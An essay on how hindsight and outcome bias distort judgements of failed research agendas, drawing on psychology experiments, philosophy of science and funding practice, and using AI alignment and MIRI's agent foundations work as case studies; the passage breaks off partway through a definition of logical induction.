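# Hindsight bias in judging which research agendas were unproductive

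## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists have studied it for fifty years and found it in many settings, including clinical diagnosis and the courts. It also bears on how scientists judge each other's work. A research agenda is a programme of work in which several people spend years on a shared problem, with a shared idea of how to solve it. Many agendas end without reaching their goal, and people then tend to say they were mistakes from the start. Sometimes this is right, but people would be tempted to say it even if it were wrong, so their verdict alone doesn't show whether an agenda was a mistake.

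Such verdicts also occur in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders, a tool for turning a neural network's internal activity into a list of readable concepts, because simpler methods had done better on a practical test. The test results can't show that anyone could have recognized sparse autoencoders as a dead end in 2023, when the work took off, because the results did not exist yet. Anyone who claims they were a dead end all along has to find reasons that were available in 2023, and has to look for them while knowing the later results.

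Knowing the outcome can cause two separate errors. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), treats hindsight bias as a mistake about predictability, in which an event seems more foreseeable afterwards than it was before. Outcome bias is a mistake about the decision, the tendency to rate it by its result even when the judge knows exactly what the decider knew. A critic who would have given sparse autoencoders a 20% chance in 2023 but now says they never had more than 2% is showing hindsight bias. Another critic might accept that the chance was 20% and that this made the work worth funding, but still call the decision bad because the work failed, which is outcome bias.

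### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that first tested hindsight bias directly, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, or a patient's course of therapy. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the passage with a final sentence added, which presented a different one of the four outcomes to each group as what had really happened. Three of these endings were false, but the students did not know that.

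Students who saw no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, even though Fischhoff had asked them to judge by the passage. False endings had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who saw no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the different events and groups, and in all 24 students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

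The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. In the same way, someone who searches the early papers of a failed agenda for warning signs may find real ones, but they will seem more important than they did to the papers' first readers.

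In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The instruction barely helped, since knowing the outcome still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. The third experiment comes closest to judging other people's research. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess what other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending overstated the others' foresight by 8.7 points.

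Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memory of what they predicted. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred. So a researcher who says "I always had doubts about that agenda" may be sincere, but the statement is weak evidence unless there is a written record from the time.

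Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, were interested in the complaint that a study's results were highly predictable and that the study therefore "need not have been conducted". People make nearly the same complaint about abandoned agendas. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, explain that everyone read how some experiments worked, then one group saw the results while the other considered the same results as a possibility. The people who had seen the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the study.

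Munnich and colleagues also describe a 1995 experiment in which people read about twelve studies of teaching methods, with either the true result or its opposite. People found the result more obvious when it came with an explanation. Retrospectives on failed agendas nearly always explain the failure. But a reader who finds the explanation convincing has learned little about whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, since a success would have come with a convincing explanation too.

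### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether the outcome of a decision changes how people rate it, even when they are told the odds the decision-maker knew. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and the seven who said no had still shown the bias.

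People judging a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description says, but a gamble leaves much less room for that suspicion. In the third experiment, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. More surprisingly, the outcome of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the $200, people rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a decision to fund one research approach looks worse when a rival approach succeeds, even if nobody could have told at the start which was better.

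Outcome bias also affects how people judge the person who made the decision. In the last of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey had 111 students imagine a partner who picked decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up. In one version, the partner drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, than after a red card. So the partner who lost both draws had reasoned better than the partner who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. If funders react in the same way, a researcher who made a sensible bet and lost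 will find the next grant harder to get than one who made a poor bet and was lucky.

Baron and Hershey thought that hindsight bias might contribute to outcome bias, because a decision looks worse if its failure seems likely in retrospect. Blank and colleagues tested this idea by asking people how successful the 2012 London Olympics had been, how foreseeable that was, and how good the decision to award them to London had been. Success and foreseeability each affected ratings of the decision, but neither had its effect through the other. If that holds generally, a critic who correctly estimates an agenda's chances as they stood in 2023 can still judge the decision to pursue it unfairly because of how it turned out.

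### Replications and remedies

The original samples were small, and attempts to replicate the hindsight bias results have had mixed success. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with d = 0.60 (d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations). They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found d = 0.40. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to reproduce the 1975 result in a preregistered study (one planned in advance) and concluded that the result has low replicability. Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference.

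An older synthesis also gives reason for some caution. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled the studies then available and found a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. It calculated that, depending on the task, between 0% and 27% of people might decide differently because of the bias. Still, I don't expect two failed replications to overturn a finding that has appeared in so many settings.

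The size of the effect is less certain and seems to depend a good deal on the task, so citing hindsight bias is not enough to dismiss a harsh judgement of an abandoned research agenda.

Outcome bias has replicated better. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people, showing each person only one ending. In the original study, the same students rated both endings, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Without this problem, the effect size was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The effect persisted among people who said that outcomes should not count (d = 0.64), though that group was small and the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

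In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff looks back on the work that followed the 1975 paper and reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. His *Prejudices about Bias* (1985) describes an earlier review of attempts to fix supposed flaws in the experimental tasks, for example by giving people more reason to try hard. None of the fixes brought a consistent improvement.

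Having to explain the opposite result seems to reduce hindsight bias. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people how an experiment could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Munnich and colleagues may have seen the same effect by accident. They found little sign of hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Everyone had to explain an alternative result before giving any ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this step removed the bias. Their experiments can't confirm this because they had no comparison group that skipped the step.

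Asking people to imagine a different outcome can backfire if the task is too demanding. In a 2002 experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, people who had to give two thoughts about a different ending to the Gurkha war found that ending more likely, while those who had to give ten found it less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of so many. It is therefore probably better to ask for the one or two best reasons why a failed agenda might have worked than for a long list. In his 2025 review, Fischhoff is also somewhat hopeful that people can be helped to reconstruct how things looked at the time. Proposals, dated forecasts and old arguments between colleagues are the natural materials for that.

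### When hindsight is reasonable

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), rejects the assumption made so far that a fair judge ignores the outcome. Hedden agrees that evidence can mislead and that unlikely things sometimes happen, but gives two independent reasons why an outcome is still a clue to how good the earlier evidence was.

First, the person judging a decision rarely has all the evidence that the person who made it had. A juror in a case about a derailed train reads a short file, while the railway's employees had years of experience with the track. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so learning that the train derailed should make the juror think it somewhat more likely that the employees had seen signs of danger. Outsiders judging a research agenda are in the same position as the juror, because they read the published papers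 but don't see the failed pilot runs.

The second reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember one step of the formula. Depending on that step, the analysis gives an exposed person either a 99.9% or a 0.1% chance of cancer. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the version that gave 99.9% was probably right, so the analyst now has better grounds for saying what the original data supported.

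Hedden puts the point in terms of expectations. Let S be the degree to which the earlier evidence supported a hypothesis H. A person shows hindsight bias if

E(S | H) > E(S),

that is, if their best estimate of S is higher once they learn that H is true. For someone who is unsure about S, this is often just what the rules of probability require. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. According to the post, anyone who is unsure exactly what they thought, and who trusts their own judgement, should raise their estimate of how strongly they expected an event once it happens. A commenter objected that the earlier probability is a fixed quantity, which later events cannot alter. That is true, but a person's knowledge of a fixed quantity can still improve.

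Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, replies that psychologists often already recognise Hedden's principles and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence of both biases remains. Baron and Hershey, for example, state that outcomes are fair evidence when the decider knew things the judge does not, so they gave their students all the relevant information. Fischhoff, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, likewise says the 1975 tasks were meant to show the bias as distinct from genuine learning.

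Hedden's first reason hardly applies to those tasks, since students read the same passage whether or not they were given an ending. The second still applies to some extent, because a student who believed the ending and was unsure what the passage supported had a reason to adjust their judgement slightly. Hedden concedes that people can adjust too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The remaining disagreement is about how much to adjust, which one can calculate for a research agenda.

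Suppose that 500 of 1,000 research agendas are sound, each with a 30% chance of success, and the other 500 are unsound, each with a 5% chance. On average, 150 of the sound agendas will succeed and 350 will fail, while 25 of the unsound ones will succeed and 475 will fail. About 42% of the failed agendas (350 of 825) would then be sound, compared with about 86% of the successful ones (150 of 175).

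| What the judge knows | Probability that the agenda was sound | Best estimate of its chance of success at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 17.5% |
| It failed | 42% | 15.6% |
| It succeeded | 86% | 26.4% |

The last column is Hedden's quantity. It changes with the outcome, so Hedden is right that a judge should not ignore the outcome altogether. But a failure changes it by only two percentage points, because most sound agendas fail too. Success is much stronger evidence, because unsound agendas hardly ever succeed. Someone who thought an agenda was worth trying, and now says it was hopeless from the start only because it failed, has changed their mind much more than the failure justifies.

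The result depends on how ambitious the work was. If a sound project would succeed 90% of the time, as one might hope of routine engineering, a single failure lowers the probability that it was sound from 50% to about 10%. With the 30% agenda, it would take eight independent failures to get below 10%, even assuming that the eight were either all sound or all unsound. A long list of failures may therefore reflect badly on a funder even when no single failure proves much. The calculation also depends on the accuracy of the 30% and 5% estimates. These have to come from what people knew when the work began, because an estimate made after the failure may already be affected by hindsight bias.

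## What separates a misdirected agenda from a reasonable bet that failed

A misdirected agenda is one that was a poor choice on the view at the time, or one that researchers continued after the evidence had turned against it. The view at the time means the probabilities and values that a well-informed person could have held when making the decision. A failed bet was a good choice on that view but did not reach its goal. Both can end in the same disappointment, so a judge has to look at more than the ending. Five questions help:

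1. Was the expected value positive on the view at the time?
2. Was strong contrary evidence available then?
3. Did the researchers update when evidence came?
4. Was the problem wrong, or only the method?
5. Was the agenda itself a poor choice, or did the field merely put too much into it?

Starting an agenda, continuing it and expanding it are separate decisions, and anyone who calls an agenda a mistake should say which decision they mean. A team may be right to spend a year on an idea but wrong to spend a fourth year on it after three bad ones. It may also be right for the team to continue but a mistake for fifty more people to join the work. Expected value matters for all three decisions, but the estimates behind it change as results come in.

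How far a criticism applies depends on whether the team chose the wrong problem or only a poor method. If a team used a poor method on an important problem, its failure is not a reason to abandon the problem. An agenda was misdirected if solving its problem would not have helped, even if the team solved it.

### Expected value

The expected value of a decision is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a research agenda, compared with the best alternative, it is

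value = pV + (1 − p)L − C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth, L is the worth of what a failure leaves behind (such as tools, trained people and negative results), and C is what the same people and money would have achieved in their best alternative use.

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of success, with V = 100, L = 5 and C = 10. Its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = 4.5, so it is a good bet even though it fails nine times in ten. If failures left nothing behind (L = 0), the expected value would be 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and the agenda would only break even. A critic who counts only successes would therefore miss the bet's entire advantage in this example.

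The result is also sensitive to p. With L = 5, the value reaches zero when the chance of success is 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. Hindsight bias alone could make a good bet look like a break-even one. In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If news of a failure doubles the odds of failure from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, the estimated chance of success falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 19.

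Even without bias, one well-informed person might have put the chance of success at 4% and another at 10%, and only the second would have backed the agenda. It therefore seems fairest to call the decision to start an agenda misdirected only if its value was negative under every estimate that informed people could defend.

Researchers deciding whether to continue can use the same formula with a revised p and with C covering only the resources they have not yet spent. Suppose bad results have cut the chance of success from 10% to 3%, but finishing would take only a fifth of the original resources, so C = 2. Even if failure would produce nothing more of value, finishing is worth 0.03 × 100 − 2 = 1. Carrying on after bad news can therefore be reasonable, and someone who objects to it has to compare the remaining chance of success with the resources still needed.

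Whether an agenda should expand depends on what the additional people add. In the break-even case above, where L = 0, suppose the first half of the resources gives an 8% chance of success and the second half raises it to 10%. Each half costs 5, so the first is worth 8 − 5 = 3 and the second 2 − 5 = −3. A critic who looks only at the total would conclude that the agenda broke even, and would miss that it was a good small project that grew too large.

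### Progressive and degenerating programmes

In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a line of research is going well. He thought we should judge a series of theories rather than a single one, because when a prediction fails, researchers usually keep their core assumptions and change something else. He called a series theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A series that is not both is degenerating.

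By this standard, an agenda should be judged by how its researchers respond to a failed experiment rather than by the failure itself. If they revise their theory to explain the failure, and the revision also correctly predicts something new, they are making progress. If every revision only excuses the latest failure, the agenda is degenerating. This helps clarify what counts as updating, since researchers can respond to every bad result without learning from any of them.

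Lakatos also thought that people can recognise a decisive experiment only with hindsight. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and found almost none. Lorentz explained the result within the ether theory by supposing that moving bodies contract, and as late as 1904 Michelson's colleagues were testing whether the contraction differs between materials. Physicists came to see the experiment as a great refutation only about 25 years after it took place, when Einstein's theory had explained it and predicted much else. So a critic who says that one early result should have ended an agenda has to show that people at the time could have told it apart from the ordinary difficulties of any young programme.

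Lakatos concluded that researchers should not drop a new programme just because it has not yet beaten an established rival, as long as it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged behind a rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905.

Some agendas are mathematical and make no predictions about experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes an earlier version of Lakatos's idea that applies to these. He accepted researchers changing the problem if the new one was at least as interesting. He called the shift degenerating when they solved only less interesting problems, in the extreme case only ones they had created themselves. For example, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This led to layers of sub-problems,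 and he solved enough of them for the work to look active, but he ended up writing technical papers on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

Paul Feyerabend objected in the same 1970 volume that these standards have no practical force without a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so it deserves some time to recover. But if it is reasonable to wait, Feyerabend asked, why not wait a little longer? Lakatos replied that his standards were for appraising programmes, not for advising researchers, who could stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record. Feyerabend thought this meant the standards could be used to condemn a programme but never to stop anyone from pursuing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos never worked out an answer, and the problem is still open.

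The standing of a research programme can change quickly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the attempt to explain IQ differences between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers.

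Feyerabend's objection works against a general deadline for science, but funders do not need one. They have to compare an agenda with whatever else they could support now, and they can stop funding it in favor of something better without claiming that it will never recover. Researchers can also set their own deadline by writing down in advance which result, by which date, would make them stop. A judge can fairly hold them to that deadline, since it does not depend on knowing how the agenda turned out.

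### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. The paper *Rationally warranted promise* refines this distinction and assesses pursuit within an economic framework. The distinction matters for abandoned agendas because a researcher can have good reason to spend three years on a hypothesis that is probably false. A critic who shows that an agenda's central idea was unlikely even on the evidence of the day has given a reason not to have accepted it, but whether pursuing it was a mistake depends on the rest of the formula.

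Laudan also held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that has been progressing faster than its rivals, as von Eckardt explains in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990). Progress here means how effectively the tradition's theories solve problems over time. By this rule, people who joined a young agenda because of its quick early results acted reasonably, even if older approaches had achieved more in total. Von Eckardt criticises the rule, using cognitive science as the main example. One difficulty is that the speed of progress depends partly on how hard the problems are, so the rule tends to favour agendas with easier problems.

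### Dividing people among rival approaches

Lakatos and Laudan mostly ask what makes a line of research worth pursuing. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asked how a community should divide its people among rival approaches. The LessWrong post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* quotes his example about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Suppose that in 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier lowered the support for the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49 and raised the support for the new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the news, leaving nobody to work on a theory that was almost as likely to be right.

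A simple calculation shows how much this could reduce a field's chance of success. Suppose a field has 20 researchers and two methods, exactly one of which can work. Method A has a 60% chance of being that one, and method B has a 40% chance. Each researcher on the workable method has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. If all 20 choose A, the field has a 59% chance of success. If 11 choose A and 9 choose B, which is the best split, the chance is 89%.

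The nine researchers on method B are working on something that will probably fail, and a critic could later tell each of them, correctly, that the evidence had favoured A all along. But the field still needed them on B. When a field puts all its researchers on A, A is still a good approach, but too many people are working on it. The twentieth researcher on A raises the chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the first to move to B would raise it by about 8.

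In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, separates the question of what the best split is from whether a community can reach it, and argues that reaching it depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model. Their project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which research approaches are points on a landscape whose shape scientists learn only by exploring it. If that is closer to the truth, a field may find out that it has put too many people on an approach only after putting them there. Researchers are also not the obvious people to blame for crowding, since funders and employers have more influence over how many people work on each approach.

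### Recovering the view at the time

Distinguishing a misdirected agenda from a reasonable bet that failed depends on estimates that people could have made before the outcome. The best source is a dated forecast, especially a numerical one, because neither its author nor a later critic can adjust it. But forecasts by people who chose to work on or fund an agenda are likely to be too optimistic, since people who expected less from it went elsewhere.

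Critics of the day are another source of evidence, but finding one proves little, because nearly every agenda has had some. If 95% of sound agendas and 99% of unsound ones had a critic in print, finding one would raise the odds that an agenda was unsound by only about 4%. It also isn't impressive that the critic turned out to be right, since someone who predicts failure for every agenda with a 10% chance of success will be right nine times in ten. A critic deserves more credit for having given the specific reason the agenda later failed, and for having expected other agendas to do better.

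The 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes distinctions of this kind. It expressed scepticism about an attempt to align AI systems (make them pursue the aims people intend) through mathematical theory, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment. It also called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Anyone who cites the post as an early warning about theory should also count it as evidence that informed people thought well of interpretability in 2023.

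Studies of how well anyone can predict research results help show how much foresight is fair to expect. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training. They asked 25 researchers in natural-language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, which idea in each pair had done better on most of the benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs from their own areas, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after seeing the scores, brought accuracy to only 60%.

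The experts also agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by chance. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. If this is typical, a claim that "everyone in the field knew" which of two methods would win deserves some suspicion.

The study is a limited guide to judging whole agendas. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. They also compared two specific methods in each pair. It may be easier to see that a ten-year programme is aiming at the wrong thing than to guess which of two similar techniques will score higher, so the result is better evidence about choices of method than about choices of problem.

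Language models did better, but only after training on similar pairs. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one idea from after that date. The system got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585, while models without the training were close to chance. It scored 63.6% on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, though random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twelve.

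The older literature contained signs of which ideas would work, and the experts mostly failed to use them, which makes it harder to call a failure unforeseeable. But an agenda should be judged by what a well-informed person could have believed at the time. It would be unfair to call researchers in 2018 misguided for missing a pattern that only a model trained on thousands of comparisons could find.

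Such models might also help with the judging. People who know an outcome can't forget it, but a model can be trained only on data from before the outcome. Someone could train a model on the literature up to a given year and use it to rate the agendas of that year. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with this kind of training match or beat the leading general ones, so the method is becoming less expensive. But so far these models have compared individual methods, and nobody has shown that they can rate programmes lasting years.

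Direct experience of experiments also seems to matter. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested language models' predictions against more than 2,600 records of AI experiments in nine research settings. Giving the models knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, and this could help more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer. If the same is true of people, researchers learn a good deal about an agenda's chances only by starting it. It would then be reasonable to judge the decision to start an agenda more leniently than the decision to continue it.

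### Was most alignment research misdirected?

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth accused most of his field of working on easy problems instead of the ones humanity must solve to survive. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares these researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

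Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. After this happens enough times, most people in the field are like Bob. Wentworth adds that many newcomers turn away from the hard part of a problem within seconds of seeing it and justify doing so afterwards, and that the heads of AI companies prefer safety theories that allow them to keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form their own community.

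Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. The story about Alice and Bob therefore explains how a field could stay misdirected, but it isn't evidence that this field is. Wentworth assumes that it is and refers readers to earlier essays for the argument.

In the formula, the dispute is mostly about V. Everyone can agree that easier problems have a higher p. Suppose one problem has a 50% chance of being solved, and another has a 10% chance and a value of 100. If C is the same for both and failure would leave nothing behind, the first is the better choice when solving it is worth more than 20. Wentworth thinks most current work is worth almost nothing because it would not remove any likely obstacle to aligning a system much more capable than people. A reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting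 is people sensibly prioritising problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also cited researcher Leo Gao's remark that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so, while a few people still do good work. If Gao is right, healthy fields also have a large share of poor work, so this does not set alignment apart.

Another, more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the final problem. If so, a judge can't dismiss an agenda just because nobody could say how it would lead to a solution.

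A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* adds an example of people confusing a problem with a method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making. According to the commenter, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, regardless of how MIRI's attempt turned out.

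### Hits-based giving

Wentworth worries that funders reward safe work with visible results. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defends funding work that will probably produce no results. The essay set out the policy of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky was willing to support projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. In principle, he considered a million dollars that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths as good as a million with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

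Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's support for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky chose these cases because they worked, and he admits in a footnote that survivorship bias is possible. But he argues that the pool was not large, since each of these philanthropists would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent ones interested in their issue even before making the gift.

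This reasoning could excuse any failure. Karnofsky distinguishes a hits-based mentality from arrogance partly by whether funders communicate their uncertainty and work hard to understand the case against their ideas. A later judge can check both without considering the outcome. But Karnofsky also did not expect every grant to be fully justified in writing, because staff might then avoid good grants that are hard to explain. This approach may lead to better grants, but it leaves less evidence of what the funder believed at the time.

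Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, is somewhat more cautious. It acknowledges that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and lists bets that have not succeeded, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness that won little of the funding it sought. Staff now forecast a grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out.

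Records like these could help answer the question Peter Wildeford raised in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, which is how often such grants succeed. If 20 independent agendas each had a 10% chance of success, all of them would fail about 12% of the time. With 30 agendas, that falls to about 4%. A funder whose 30 agendas all failed would have good reason to think it had overestimated their chances, even if nobody could say which ones it should have turned down.

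## Agent foundations research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran two research programmes that are easy to confuse. From 2013 it published mathematical work on what its staff called highly reliable agent design. In 2017 it began a second programme and kept most of the details private. The institute's director was referring to the second programme when he wrote in 2020 that a project had "largely failed".

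MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly explaining the problems of AI safety, then changed its name and turned to technical research in 2013. Its first research agenda followed in 2014.

### The problems MIRI chose

Highly reliable agent design meant describing completely, from first principles, how an ideal agent would reason and decide, while leaving efficiency for later. One of its research problems was logical uncertainty. An agent may know all the axioms of arithmetic and still not know whether a given statement follows from them, because working it out would take too long. Until it has worked that out, it needs a sensible way to assign the statement a probability.

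MIRI also worked on decision theory, since standard theories work poorly when the world contains copies of the agent or something that can predict it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. MIRI's researchers studied the case where the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots can prove this about each other, so they cooperate even in a single round.

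The textbook model treats an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player and the board. A real AI system is part of the world and much smaller than the world it has to model. It may also have to reason about itself, or about a successor more capable than it is. MIRI called the resulting set of problems embedded agency.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought such problems mattered. The most convincing case Dewey found starts from the claim that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system after a certain point. Designers without a satisfying account of how the system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, called this a decent summary but put the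 claim about minor mistakes differently. He thought that small mistakes early in a design could make the resulting system extremely hard to align.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses a good student. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared work on AI safety to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. On this view, a theorem can be a success even if no engineer ever uses it. That makes the agenda hard to judge, because outsiders find it much easier to check whether a method works than to check whether somebody is less confused.

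### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty is an example of this kind of progress. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory forbids this because it requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

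Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners who have not had time to work everything out. It treats their probabilities as prices in a market. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), sets out the definition in these steps:

1. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is also its probability for φ.
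2. A slow theorem prover produces a growing list of proved statements. Dₙ is the list on day n.
3. A trader is a program that looks at the prices and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. Each day, one works out what the trader's holdings would be worth under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss.

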